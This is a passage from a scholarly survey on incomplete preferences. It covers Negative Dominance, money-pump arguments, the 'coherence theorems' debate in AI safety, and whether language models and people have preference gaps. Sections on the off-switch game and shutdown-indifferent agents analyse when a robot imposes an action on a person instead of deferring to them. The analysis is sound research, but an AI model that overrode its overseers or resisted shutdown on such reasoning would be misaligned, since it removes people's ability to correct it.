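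Gilboa and colleagues concede that Caution is extreme. If the agent has no information about the states, Caution requires them to choose a guaranteed 0 over an act that yields a utility of 1 in every state except one, where it yields slightly less than 0. Without Caution, the complete relation can use a smaller set of probabilities than the incomplete one. It could even use a single probability from the set and maximise expected utility, in which case every choice is E-admissible.

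Their model excludes unsettled values by assuming that the agent can rank all constant acts. For lotteries, an Aumann utility, such as x = 0.5, can supply the complete relation. Maxmin is harder to apply to lotteries because it compares scores under different functions, so its recommendation depends on how we scale them. With worst at 0 and best at 1, the lowest score of middle is 0.3 and that of the 50% lottery is 0.5, so the agent should choose the lottery. If we fix worst at 0 and middle at 1 instead, middle always scores 1 and the 50% lottery scores 0.5/x, which can be as low as about 0.71, so the agent should choose middle.

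## Should a rational agent with gaps accept the axioms?

Two disputes bear on whether the theorems describe rational agents. The first is about independence, which must hold for any exact representation by expected utilities. Independence can require an agent with gaps to prefer a lottery even when the agent prefers none of its prizes to what it already has. The second is about completeness. Some philosophers argue that gaps are irrational because an agent with them can trade its way to something worse than it started with.

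### Preferring a gamble but none of its prizes

Suppose two utility functions represent an agent's preferences. Outcome P scores 10 under the first and 0 under the second, Q scores 0 and 10, and R scores 4 under both. The agent can't rank P or Q against R. A coin flip between P and Q has an expected score of 5 under both functions, so the agent strictly prefers the flip to R, even though it prefers neither of the flip's possible results to R.

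Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes an axiom that forbids this preference. Negative Dominance states that if an agent strictly prefers lottery f to lottery g, then it strictly prefers some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g. This is hard to deny for complete preferences, where it amounts to the principle that g is at least as good as f whenever every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f. When preferences have gaps, Negative Dominance no longer follows from that weaker principle.

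The agent with outcomes worst, middle and best never violates Negative Dominance, because it ranks all three outcomes and has gaps only between lotteries. In section 7 it preferred a coin toss between middle and the 50% lottery to an option C that it could not rank against either. Negative Dominance allows this because the 50% lottery is not a final outcome. The conflict arises when the outcomes themselves are hard to compare, like the two careers in section 1.

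*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) illustrates the conflict with Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She always wants more of either, and each extra marble or matchstick is worth as much to her as the last. She neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake. She would give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles, but she can't rank gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles against keeping what she has, and she can't rank the reverse trade against it either. In the Hard Game, a fair coin decides which of these two trades she makes.

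Mira's preferences fit a set of utility functions that give a matchstick the value w and a marble the value 1 − w, with w anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The trade on heads has value 6w − 2 and the trade on tails has value 4 − 6w, so each ranges from −0.5 to 2.5. The game's value is the average of the two, which is 1 for every w, so the set implies that she prefers to play.

Lederman argues that this preference would have no explanation. Mira doesn't value gambling for its own sake, so if she prefers one gamble to another, the reason must be the prizes, and she prefers neither prize to what she has.

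### Lederman's theorem

One could try to keep Negative Dominance by giving up only the practice of valuing a gamble at its average in both goods. The Hard Game gains one matchstick and one marble on average. So does a game that wins four of each on heads and loses two of each on tails, but that game's prizes are easy to rank, a difference that averaging ignores.

The theorem shows that this concession isn't enough, because the theorem applies averages only to gambles in a single good, where nothing of this kind is lost. The pair (4, −2) stands for gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.

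1. Mira is indifferent between not playing and a coin flip that wins or loses four matchsticks. The same is true of a coin flip that wins or loses four marbles.
2. By independence, she is indifferent between not playing and a gamble that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) an equal chance.
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each replacement adds four of one good, so by independence she strictly prefers the new gamble to not playing.
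4. Two of its prizes, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles, so an even chance of each is worth (4, −2). The other two, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), differ only in matchsticks, and an even chance of each is worth (−2, 4). By independence, the gamble is as good as a coin flip between (4, −2) and (−2, 4), which is the Hard Game.

So Mira must prefer the Hard Game to not playing, contrary to Negative Dominance.

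Lederman shows that the proof still works without Mira's unusual tastes, for example if the agent values each extra marble less than the last or dislikes risk. It is enough that the agent values every gamble in one good the same as a sure amount strictly between some of its prizes, and values any amount between a larger and a smaller one the same as some gamble between those two. The conflict also requires two unranked prizes whose average the agent can rank. An agent who treats the two goods alike and is undecided about some trades will normally have such a pair.

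A set of utility functions can satisfy Negative Dominance if it is large enough. Lederman's example is the set of all functions that never decrease when either good increases. An agent with this set prefers one gamble to another only if it can get the first from the second by moving probability from worse prizes to better ones. That agent can't rank not playing against a coin flip that wins a hundred marbles or loses one. One function in its set assigns 1 to any holding at least as large as the present one in both goods and 0 to everything else, so the flip scores 0.5 and not playing scores 1. Avoiding the conflict this way leaves very few gambles ranked.

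### A theory without independence

Lederman's alternative keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence. If an agent can rank all the prizes of a gamble against one another, the gamble is worth its expected value. For other gambles, the theory requires only that the agent respect stochastic dominance, which means preferring a gamble that results from another by improving some prizes and making none worse. So Mira should prefer a game that wins four of each good or loses two of each, but need not prefer the Hard Game.

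Lederman proves that these principles are consistent, but his proof is for an agent who can't rank any trade of one good for another. Mira is less undecided, since she has a price for a matchstick. The theory also has no known counterpart to the expected utility formula, and Lederman leaves open whether its principles have a common rationale.

Lederman's theory also violates independence in an unfamiliar way. The economist Maurice Allais argued in 1953 that people reasonably violate the axiom when mixing takes away a sure gain, and later theories explain this by the value people put on security. In Lederman's theory, an agent can be indifferent between not playing and each of the two gambles in step 1, yet not be indifferent between not playing and a coin flip that decides which gamble to play. Lederman doesn't see how a concern for security could explain this, and concludes that these violations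 need a new justification.

Giving up independence doesn't remove every conflict with Negative Dominance either. Suppose each gamble is equivalent to some sure outcome, and the number of matchsticks in that outcome depends only on the gamble's chances of winning and losing matchsticks. If the same is true for marbles, these assumptions contradict Negative Dominance even without independence. Lederman thinks neither assumption is well motivated, but he acknowledges that the result could be taken as evidence against his axiom.

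### What defenders of independence can reply

Someone who accepts the set of utility functions can explain Mira's preference for the Hard Game by the two prizes together, though neither explains it alone. On every way of valuing the two goods that she finds acceptable, her possible loss on one side of the coin is worth less than her possible gain on the other. Negative Dominance assumes that a single pair of outcomes must explain the preference. Maximality made a similar assumption in section 7 when it permitted an option that, on every utility function, scored below at least one of two others. People who reject that option have a reason to reject Negative Dominance too.

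A second reply comes from repeating the game. In two rounds, Mira has a one-half chance of gaining two of each good, a one-quarter chance of (8, −4) and a one-quarter chance of (−4, 8). Negative Dominance allows her to prefer two rounds to none, because she prefers one possible result to what she has. But it forbids her to prefer playing the first round alone to not playing, and, however that round turns out, to prefer playing the second to stopping. A defender of the axiom can say that two rounds together offer a preferred result and a single round does not. It still seems strange that she could want to play both rounds and yet, at each step, have no preference for playing the next one.

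The third reply concerns plans. Suppose we improve the two gambles in step 1 so that one wins five matchsticks or loses three, and the other wins five marbles or loses three. An agent who values single-good gambles at their averages prefers each of these to not playing. If a coin decides which gamble is on offer, the agent will want to play whichever way it lands. Yet in the relation Lederman constructs for his consistency proof, the agent does not, before the coin lands, prefer the plan of playing to the plan of not playing, a mismatch that Independence is meant to rule out.

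These replies make independence the more attractive of the two axioms, but it is still odd to want a gamble without wanting any of its prizes.

Stronger versions of Negative Dominance are easier to reject. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the careers from section 1 someone gets, where A+ is again A with a slightly higher salary. The first ticket yields A+ on heads and B on tails. The second yields B on heads and A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the person can't rank the two results. But the first ticket offers even chances of A+ and B, and the second even chances of A and B, so stochastic dominance requires a preference for the first. The philosopher Caspar Hare introduced cases like this in 2010 under the name "opaque sweetening".

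Some philosophers hold that a gamble is acceptable if it is certain not to yield a result the person disprefers. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2014), argued that decision theory should make room for agents with gaps, and defended a similar criterion called Competitiveness. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call the principle Statewise Maximality and argue against it. Two of the arguments they reject are that the person would have no preference if fully informed about the coin, and that only final outcomes matter. This dispute does not affect Negative Dominance, which compares every prize of one ticket with every prize of the other, and A+ is better than A. So one can accept Negative Dominance and still prefer the first ticket. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, starts from the same puzzle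 and derives a further set of plausible constraints that no decision theory for such agents can satisfy together.

### A money pump for gaps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with a worse version of what it had at the start. Suppose the agent in the running example, whose x ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, holds the 55% lottery. Someone offers it middle in exchange for that lottery, and then the 50% lottery in exchange for middle. The agent can't rank middle against either lottery, so its preferences permit both trades. If it accepts both, its chance of best falls from 55% to 50% and it gains nothing in return.

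The loss can be much larger. The agent could start with the 69% lottery and exchange it for middle, then for the 31% lottery, then for an 80% chance of middle, then for the 25% lottery, then for a 60% chance of middle, and then for the 19% lottery. Its preferences permit each of these six exchanges, considered on its own.

An agent with complete preferences never faces this problem. If it were indifferent between the 55% lottery and middle, and between middle and the 50% lottery, transitivity would make it indifferent between the two lotteries. E-admissibility, the rule from section 7 that permits whatever is best under some function in the set, doesn't help an agent with gaps unless the agent uses the same function throughout. Otherwise the rule permits both exchanges, because middle is best in the first when x is 0.6 and the 50% lottery is best in the second when x is 0.4.

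At each step, the agent could also have refused without acting against any preference. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls such a pump non-forcing and concedes that it is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up merely exchanging middle for the 55% lottery. But he doesn't think this excuses the agent. His argument assumes that the agent knows all the offers in advance, and it has four steps.

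1. It is irrational to make a sequence of choices that ends with a worse version of something one could have kept.
2. If the agent's preferences and beliefs are rational, one of the individual choices must be at fault.
3. The second choice can't be at fault. By then the 55% lottery is no longer available, and the agent doesn't prefer middle to the 50% lottery.
4. So the first choice is at fault. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so the first choice is irrational even if the agent goes on to keep middle.

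On this view a rational agent with gaps must take precautions, so it should keep the 55% lottery instead of moving to a choice between middle and the 50% lottery. Awkwardly, an agent that is certain it would keep middle may exchange the 55% lottery for middle directly, but may not move to the choice, even though it is sure to get middle there too. Gustafsson answers that his argument doesn't depend on what the agent believes, and that anyone who thinks certainty helps must claim that the second choice depends on more than the options still available.

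### From a permitted loss to a forced one

The precaution protects the agent from the simple pump, but Gustafsson designs another that turns it against the agent. With numbers from the running example, it offers these choices in order:

1. Take the 54% lottery, or go on.
2. Take the 53% lottery, or go on.
3. Take middle, or go on.
4. Choose between the 55% lottery and a 99% chance of middle, with worst otherwise.

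The agent reasons backwards from step 4, where it can't rank the two options and might take either. At step 3, going on could leave it with the 99% chance of middle, which is worse than middle, and can't get it anything it prefers to middle, so under the precaution it takes middle. At step 2 it is therefore choosing between the 53% lottery and middle, and it might take either. At step 1, going on could leave it with the 53% lottery and can't get it anything it prefers to the 54% lottery, so it takes the 54% lottery. But it could have had the 55% lottery by going on three times and choosing it at step 4.

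This argument is much stronger than the simple pump because the agent has to accept the loss at step 1. It also needs more assumptions. The most important is the one in step 3 of Gustafsson's earlier argument, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this assumption, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on what it has already given up.

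### Remembering what one turned down

An agent can avoid these losses if its past refusals guide its later choices. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that an agent never choose an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In the simple pump, an agent that follows this policy and gives up the 55% lottery for middle will then refuse the 50% lottery.

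The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X. Both options would then be worse than X, and an agent that had foreseen this would have kept X.

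Gustafsson's longer pump fails against this agent too. By step 4 the agent has turned down middle, so its policy rules out the 99% chance of middle and leaves the 55% lottery. By step 2 it has turned down the 54% lottery, so it won't take the 53% lottery. Going on from step 1 therefore leads to middle or the 55% lottery. Neither is worse than the 54% lottery and the 55% lottery is better, so the agent should now go on under Gustafsson's rule of precaution.

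In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves more general results of this kind. He distinguishes an agent that no one can force into a loss from an agent that never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it. The simple pump tests the second, higher standard.

Petersen's rule adapts one from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley's rule removes every option the agent disprefers to another, then every option the agent regards as equal to one already removed. Petersen applies the rule to whole plans and adds that the agent may not follow a plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. His agents' preferences need not be transitive, but they must not contain a cycle that includes a strict preference.

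He shows that the rule meets the higher standard for three kinds of planner:

- A naive planner picks an acceptable plan at every step, without asking whether it will stick to it. With uncertain events, the proof assumes that their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- A sophisticated planner predicts its later choices and reasons backwards. The proof doesn't need that assumption about probabilities, but Bradley's rule without Petersen's addition would not be enough.
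- A resolute planner picks a plan at the start and carries it out, so it never ends with something it ranked lower at the start.

The natural objection is that these agents care about a sunk cost. At the second step of the simple pump the 55% lottery is gone, and Gustafsson asks why its earlier availability should matter to a choice between middle and the 50% lottery. That question is hard to answer for an agent with complete preferences, because its preferences between the remaining options settle what to do. An agent with a gap needs some other basis for choosing, and its own history is a better one than a coin toss, since using it prevents a loss by the agent's own standards. So Decision-Tree Separability seems much less compelling for an agent with gaps than for one without, and an argument for completeness can't just assume it. Gustafsson defends the principle separately, against resolute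 planners among others, so what rationality requires remains open. But the results of Thornley and Petersen show that gaps alone don't make losses unavoidable.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety have often relied on the stronger claim that, according to "coherence theorems", any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, since such systems won't make this mistake. Thornley argues that no theorem shows this.

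| Theorem or argument often cited | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected utility representation. None of the three mentions losing strategies. |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that violate the rules of probability or of updating expose an agent to sure losses. They don't restrict its preferences. |
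| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities. |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being worse than another exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, given complete and transitive preferences. |

The last of these comes closest, but it assumes completeness. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but they depend on substantive assumptions such as Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson also assumes completeness in his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity. If the pump for completeness fails, these other pumps give an agent with gaps no reason to accept the other axioms. The case for independence must then rest on arguments like those about Mira.

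Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a coherence theorem is easy to prove. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no cycle of moves makes it pay a positive total. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first, or the three moves would be a money pump.

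Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out cycles without establishing expected utility. Shah acknowledged that the theorem builds in completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. They eventually agreed that an agent with complete and transitive preferences that avoids such losing strategies must be representable as maximising expected utility. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or had left an assumption unstated, as people often do when they describe a theorem in English. Shah also held that one needs a separate argument to show that an AI system will have goals at all. On either reading, the theorem doesn't apply to an agent with gaps.

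### Does remembering close the gaps?

The policy may protect an agent but make its gaps disappear from its behaviour. Suppose the agent in the running example exchanges the 69% lottery for middle. From then on it refuses every lottery with less than a 69% chance of best. Anyone who sees only its later choices would conclude that it values middle at 0.69 or more, although it still can't rank middle against the 50% lottery. Petersen calls this worry trammelling.

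He replies that if the agent knew the offers in advance, it has lost nothing. The 50% lottery was never an acceptable result while the 69% lottery was available, and both the 69% lottery and middle were acceptable from the start. The agent picked one of these, but nothing required it to pick that one. If an unforeseen offer arrives later, the agent's earlier choices can narrow what it will accept. Petersen proves that this narrowing is limited, and that some sets of options stay unranked however many choices the agent faces.

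*Why Not Subagents?*, by the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, claims that agents with gaps will tend to make commitments that complete their preferences. Thornley replies, in the discussion of the piece, that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one rule, which refuses any exchange that lowers the score under at least one function. An agent that follows this rule and holds the 50% lottery will refuse middle, and so miss the chance to exchange it for the 55% lottery later. That agent has an incentive to make such a commitment, but an agent that follows Petersen's rule does not, because it already avoids such losses.

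Wentworth raised a different objection in the discussion of Petersen's article. For practical purposes, such as designing a system that won't interfere with its own shutdown, only what the agent does matters, not what it might acceptably have done. Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. On this view, the rule makes all the trammelling happen at the start.

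Petersen replied that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent offered the 50% lottery, the 55% lottery and middle might take middle one day and the 55% lottery the next, so the first choice wasn't evidence that it prefers middle. This reply works if the two days are separate problems. But if the agent remembers what it turned down from one problem to the next, as Thornley's policy seems to require, it will never take the 50% lottery after the first day, even when the only alternative is middle. So how much of the gap shows in the agent's choices depends on how long it remembers what it turned down.

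## Can the set be learned from choices?

The theorems derive a set of utility functions from an agent's preferences. But someone who wants to learn another person's preferences, such as the developer of an AI assistant, usually has only a record of choices. In most such records the choices are forced, meaning that the person had to pick one of two options and could not answer that neither was better.

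### How a forced choice hides a gap

Suppose a person whose x runs from 0.3 to 0.7 repeatedly chooses between middle and the 50% lottery, tossing a mental coin each time. This person picks each option about half the time, as does someone with complete preferences who values middle at exactly 0.5 and sometimes makes mistakes.

The usual model of such mistakes adds an independent random error to the utility of each option, and the person picks whichever total is higher. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of picking p over q is

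Φ((u(p) − u(q)) / (√2·σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers.

The small-improvement test from section 1 can distinguish the two people. The table shows how often each picks the first option of a pair, with √2·σ set at 0.04. The last column describes a third person, who also has the gap but makes each forced choice by drawing a new value of x from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.04.

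| Pair | Noisy, x = 0.5 | Gap, tosses a coin | Gap, draws a fresh x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% lottery or middle | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% lottery or middle | 89% | 50% | 89% |
| 55% lottery or 50% lottery | 89% | 100% | 100% |

The second row distinguishes the coin-tosser from the noisy person, unless the noisy person is very noisy. If √2·σ were 0.4, the noisy person would pick the 55% lottery over middle only 55% of the time, which is hard to tell from a coin toss. But that person would also pick the 55% lottery over the 50% lottery only 55% of the time, whereas the coin-tosser would always pick the 55% lottery. A single level of noise cannot produce both random choices against middle and consistent choices of the better lottery.

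Even the third row doesn't prove there is a gap. The choices in the last column could also come from someone with complete preferences whose liking for middle varies from day to day. Someone who always falls back on middle when undecided would choose exactly like a person with complete preferences and x = 0.7, so no record of forced choices, however long, could reveal their gap.

### An assistant that learns from forced choices

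Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out how hidden gaps in a person's preferences affect a machine that learns from that person's choices. They build on the "off-switch game" of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot proposes a change to the status quo. The robot can carry out the proposal, do nothing, or defer to a person, who either allows the proposal or switches the robot off and keeps the status quo. The robot aims only to maximise the person's utility, but it has to learn that utility from the person's past choices.

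The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions and updates it by Bayes' rule. The person chooses with the random errors described above. Benavoli and colleagues call the person rational if the errors vanish and boundedly rational otherwise, and find the robot's best action in each case.

| | Robot certain of the utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Deferring ties with the best other action | Deferring is always optimal |
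| Boundedly rational person | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the numbers |

Suppose the status quo is middle and the robot proposes the 55% lottery. A robot certain that x is 0.5 expects 0.55 from acting. If it defers, it expects slightly less, because the person will sometimes keep middle by mistake. A robot that thinks x is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 also expects 0.55 from acting, but a rational person would take the lottery in the first case and keep middle in the second, for an average of 0.625. If the person errs with probability e, the average is 0.625 − 0.2e, so deferring is still better if e is below 0.375. The general proof for a rational person uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the higher of two numbers is never less than the higher of their averages.

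In 1,000 simulated games where robots learned from 30 noisy choices, a robot that kept only the best-fitting utility function never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate probability distribution over utility functions sometimes did.

Benavoli and colleagues next consider a person who makes no mistakes but has two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂. When forced to choose between incomparable options, this person scores each option by wν₁ + (1−w)ν₂, drawing a new weight w for every choice. The weight comes from a Beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with mean t and a strength parameter s. The distribution narrows as s grows.

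Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which p outscores q under the two functions. The person picks p when wD₁ + (1−w)D₂ is positive. For large s, w is approximately normal with mean t and variance τ² = t(1−t)/s. The weighted difference is then approximately normal too, with mean tD₁ + (1−t)D₂ and standard deviation τ|D₁ − D₂|. So the chance of picking p is approximately

Φ((tD₁ + (1−t)D₂) / (τ|D₁ − D₂|)).

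This is the formula for a person who chooses noisily using the single utility function tν₁ + (1−t)ν₂, except that the amount of noise depends on the pair of options. A rational person with a preferential gap therefore looks boundedly rational to a robot.

The last column of the first table is an example, with x = 0.3 for ν₁, x = 0.7 for ν₂, t = 0.5 and s = 25. For the 55% lottery against middle, D₁ is 0.25 and D₂ is −0.15, so the mean difference is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. For two lotteries between best and worst, D₁ equals D₂, so there is no noise.

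A robot that is certain of the averaged utility will not defer to this person. It expects 0.55 from imposing the 55% lottery and about 0.545 from asking, because the person would keep middle in 11% of cases, which the robot counts as mistakes. They aren't mistakes, since the person prefers neither option. The loss of 0.005 appears only when the two functions are averaged, and section 4 showed that the preferences don't single out any particular average.

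The derivation assumes that the person resolves gaps at random. Someone who used the same weight every time would show no noise, and the robot would have no reason to avoid asking. Benavoli and colleagues note that other random procedures have the same effect as theirs. They call the common practice of training language models on forced choices between two answers "flawed from the start". Their result shows how incomparable answers would distort such data, but not how often annotators face them.

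### Learning more than one utility function

The paper's remedy is to let people keep more than one option. In its example, the options are numbers between 1 and 9 and the person has two utility functions. Offered 2.8 and 6.8, the person keeps only 6.8, which scores higher under both functions. Offered 5.2 and 6.8, the person keeps both, because 6.8 scores higher under the first function (9.47 against 9.1) and 5.2 scores higher under the second (8.88 against 3.05). The learning program searches for pairs of functions under which no kept option scores higher than another on both functions, and each rejected option is matched or beaten on both by some kept option. From 100 such choices among 60 options, it recovers both functions up to order-preserving transformations.

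That is less than the theorems provide, because the choices do not involve lotteries. To learn that x runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the program would need choices between the middle option and gambles with known probabilities.

Benavoli and colleagues then repeat the analysis of the off-switch game with a separate payoff for each utility function, so that one action dominates another only if it is better under both functions. They assume that a person who does not rank the proposal above the status quo keeps the status quo. They claim that if a robot allows for incomplete preferences in this way, deferring to a rational person is never dominated, even if the robot is certain of the person's utilities.

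This is correct if the robot is certain, but it can fail if the robot is uncertain. Suppose one function measures length of life and the other quality of life. The robot thinks the patient is equally likely to score a treatment 2.5 higher on length and 0.5 lower on quality, or the reverse. The patient knows which is true but can't rank the treatment against the status quo in either case, and so keeps the status quo. Deferring therefore gains nothing, while giving the treatment without asking has an expected gain of 1 on both measures.

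This is Mira's Hard Game from section 8, with the robot's uncertainty in place of the coin. The paper's proof applies Jensen's inequality to each function separately, which works only if the patient's choice gets the higher score on both measures at once. A trade-off makes that impossible. A robot that accepted Lederman's Negative Dominance would not prefer acting here, because neither possible result is better than the status quo. So whether learning several functions preserves the robot's reason to ask depends on the dispute about independence.

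### Prompts as states

A developer also has to compare whole language models, each of which answers many prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that this problem has the same mathematical form as choice under uncertainty. A language model assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, just as a horse lottery assigns each state of the world a lottery over outcomes.

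If the developer's preferences over models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, there is a function r(s, y), giving the value of response y to prompt s, such that the developer prefers the model with the higher total

Σₛ Σᵧ π(y|s)·r(s, y),

where π(y|s) is the model's probability of giving response y to prompt s. This is the state-dependent representation from section 6. An axiom that made utilities independent of the prompt would be absurd here, since a good answer to one question is usually a bad answer to another. The function r is unique up to one positive multiplier for all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt.

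Because the multiplier is shared, r reflects how much each prompt matters, which choices between two responses to the same prompt don't reveal. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always find the best available model. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers can agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, and so prefer different models. Their recorded choices are identical, so any such method gives them both the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

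The paper assumes completeness throughout. Without completeness, but with the stronger continuity axiom from section 3, a set of functions r replaces the single function, and a preference holds only when all of them agree. The theorem in that section applies because there are finitely many prompts and responses, so the dimension is finite.

A developer could then rank every pair of responses to every prompt and still be unable to rank two models. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical answer, while model B improves the style of two other answers, and each style improvement adds 1 to utility. If the medical correction adds anywhere from 1.5 to 10, depending on the utility function, A is better under functions where it adds more than 2 and worse under those where it adds less.

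An outside observer who saw only forced choices within prompts would be equally unable to rank A and B, even if the developer had a definite ranking. The observer's set would contain every positive value for the medical correction. That range would reflect what the observer hasn't learned, so it couldn't show whether there is a gap in the developer's preferences.

### Do language models have gaps?

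In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to 23 language models. Each question paired two outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and they told the models to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the outcomes in reverse order, and fitted a random utility model in which each outcome has its own average utility and amount of noise.

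Larger models chose more consistently across repetitions, and Mazeika and colleagues treat this decisiveness as a proxy for completeness. For the largest models, three choices formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The fitted utility of a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes in larger models. When the question was open-ended, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

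These results are strong evidence that the choices of large models are orderly. They are much weaker evidence of completeness, because the question format gives a model no way to report that it can't compare two options. A model that always used middle when undecided would be perfectly decisive, never produce a cycle and pass the lottery test with x = 0.7. Even when indecision shows in the choices, it is hard to identify. A model that always answered "A" would pick each outcome half the time across the two orders, which looks the same as indifference or a coin toss between incomparable options.

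A good fit doesn't settle the matter either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome (religions, animals, countries and policies). A single utility ranking predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. But if one scores accuracy on majority choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did, a single ranking would also fit the person who draws a fresh x around 0.5, because that person's majority choices agree perfectly with x = 0.5.

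Choice frequencies reveal more than majority choices do. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if an agent picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then it picks a over c at least as often as it picks a over b and at least as often as it picks b over c. A noisy agent with one utility function and equal noise on every option satisfies this condition. The person who draws a fresh x violates it, because they always pick the 55% lottery over the 50% lottery and pick the 50% lottery over middle half the time, but pick the 55% lottery over middle only 89% of the time.

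*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports violations of this condition in a range of openly available models, and finds that one ranking with independent noise doesn't explain them. The experiment used four wordings of each question and both orders of the options. The paper proposes that a model has several rankings, which is close to drawing one function from a set for each choice. However, two of the four datasets concern facts, the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. These have a true order, so several rankings of them suggest patchy knowledge. The other two datasets, of jokes and of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, are better candidates for real gaps in preference.

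Other experiments define the axioms in ways that affect what they can find:

- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models on four axioms, and describes completeness as always being able to form a preference between two lotteries. A model can produce an answer every time without having such a preference.
- *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks which of two moral principles it is worse to violate, for seven principles. In its weaker test, the choices fit a ranking if the model follows it at least half the time on each pair. The person who draws a fresh x would pass.
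- *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examines the probabilities a model assigns to its next token, the unit of text it produces. Within one prompt, these probabilities automatically fit a random utility model, so any test of consistency has to compare different prompts.

Letting the model answer that it can't decide may not reveal the gaps in its preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers described someone's preferences to two models and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. The models always answered correctly when the description settled the question. When it left the bundles incomparable, they almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", however the researchers worded the description. The experiment tested reasoning about stated preferences, not the models' own, but it suggests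 that a model's failure to report a gap is poor evidence that its preferences have none.

### Asking people about their gaps

The running example is easy to measure with people, because they can answer "can't choose". Suppose someone ranks middle above the 20% lottery and below the 80% lottery, but can't rank it against the 50% lottery. The lower end of the gap then lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the upper end between 0.5 and 0.8. Each further question can halve one of these intervals, so ten more questions locate both ends to within 0.01. If there are several intermediate outcomes, some questions must be about mixtures of them, as in the disc and square example in section 4.

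Asking for a price gives more detail than a forced choice, but it still doesn't reveal when a labeller's preferences are incomplete. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers the most they would pay to get the better of two responses, and collected over 25,000 judgements. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than picking the better response.

In one experiment, labellers also said which of two whole models they preferred, when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on forced choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. So the prices contain information about how much each prompt matters. But a labeller who can't say whether an improvement is worth $2 or $5 still has to name one number. Asking for both the highest price the labeller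 would certainly pay and the lowest they would certainly refuse would record the gap between the two, much as Karni and Vierø measure it.

People may also answer "can't choose" to save effort, so that answer should affect what they get. For example, a coin toss could then decide between the two options, p and q. By independence, someone who prefers p to q also prefers p to the coin toss, so giving up the choice leaves them worse off. If they can't rank p and q, they can't rank the toss against either option, so giving up the choice doesn't leave them with something they consider worse.

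That still gives a person with a gap no positive reason to report it, even with a small bonus for using the coin. Suppose the bonus adds a 1% chance of best to a toss between middle and the 50% lottery. The toss then scores 0.5x + 0.26, which is more than middle when x is below 0.52 and less when x is above it, so the person can't rank the improved toss against middle either. An indifferent person would always take the bonus, and a person with a strong enough preference never would. A person with a gap might do either, so a single refusal can't show whether the person has a preference or a gap.

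## What does the set stand for when the values are an AI's?

Someone who knew all of an AI system's preferences could still be unsure what the utility functions in its set stand for. They might be guesses about a single correct function, the values of the different people the system serves, or valuations the system itself is undecided between. The same set can describe all three cases, but an assistant should behave differently in each. It also matters whether an analyst derived the set from preferences the system already had or a designer wrote the set down first.

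### Two routes to a set

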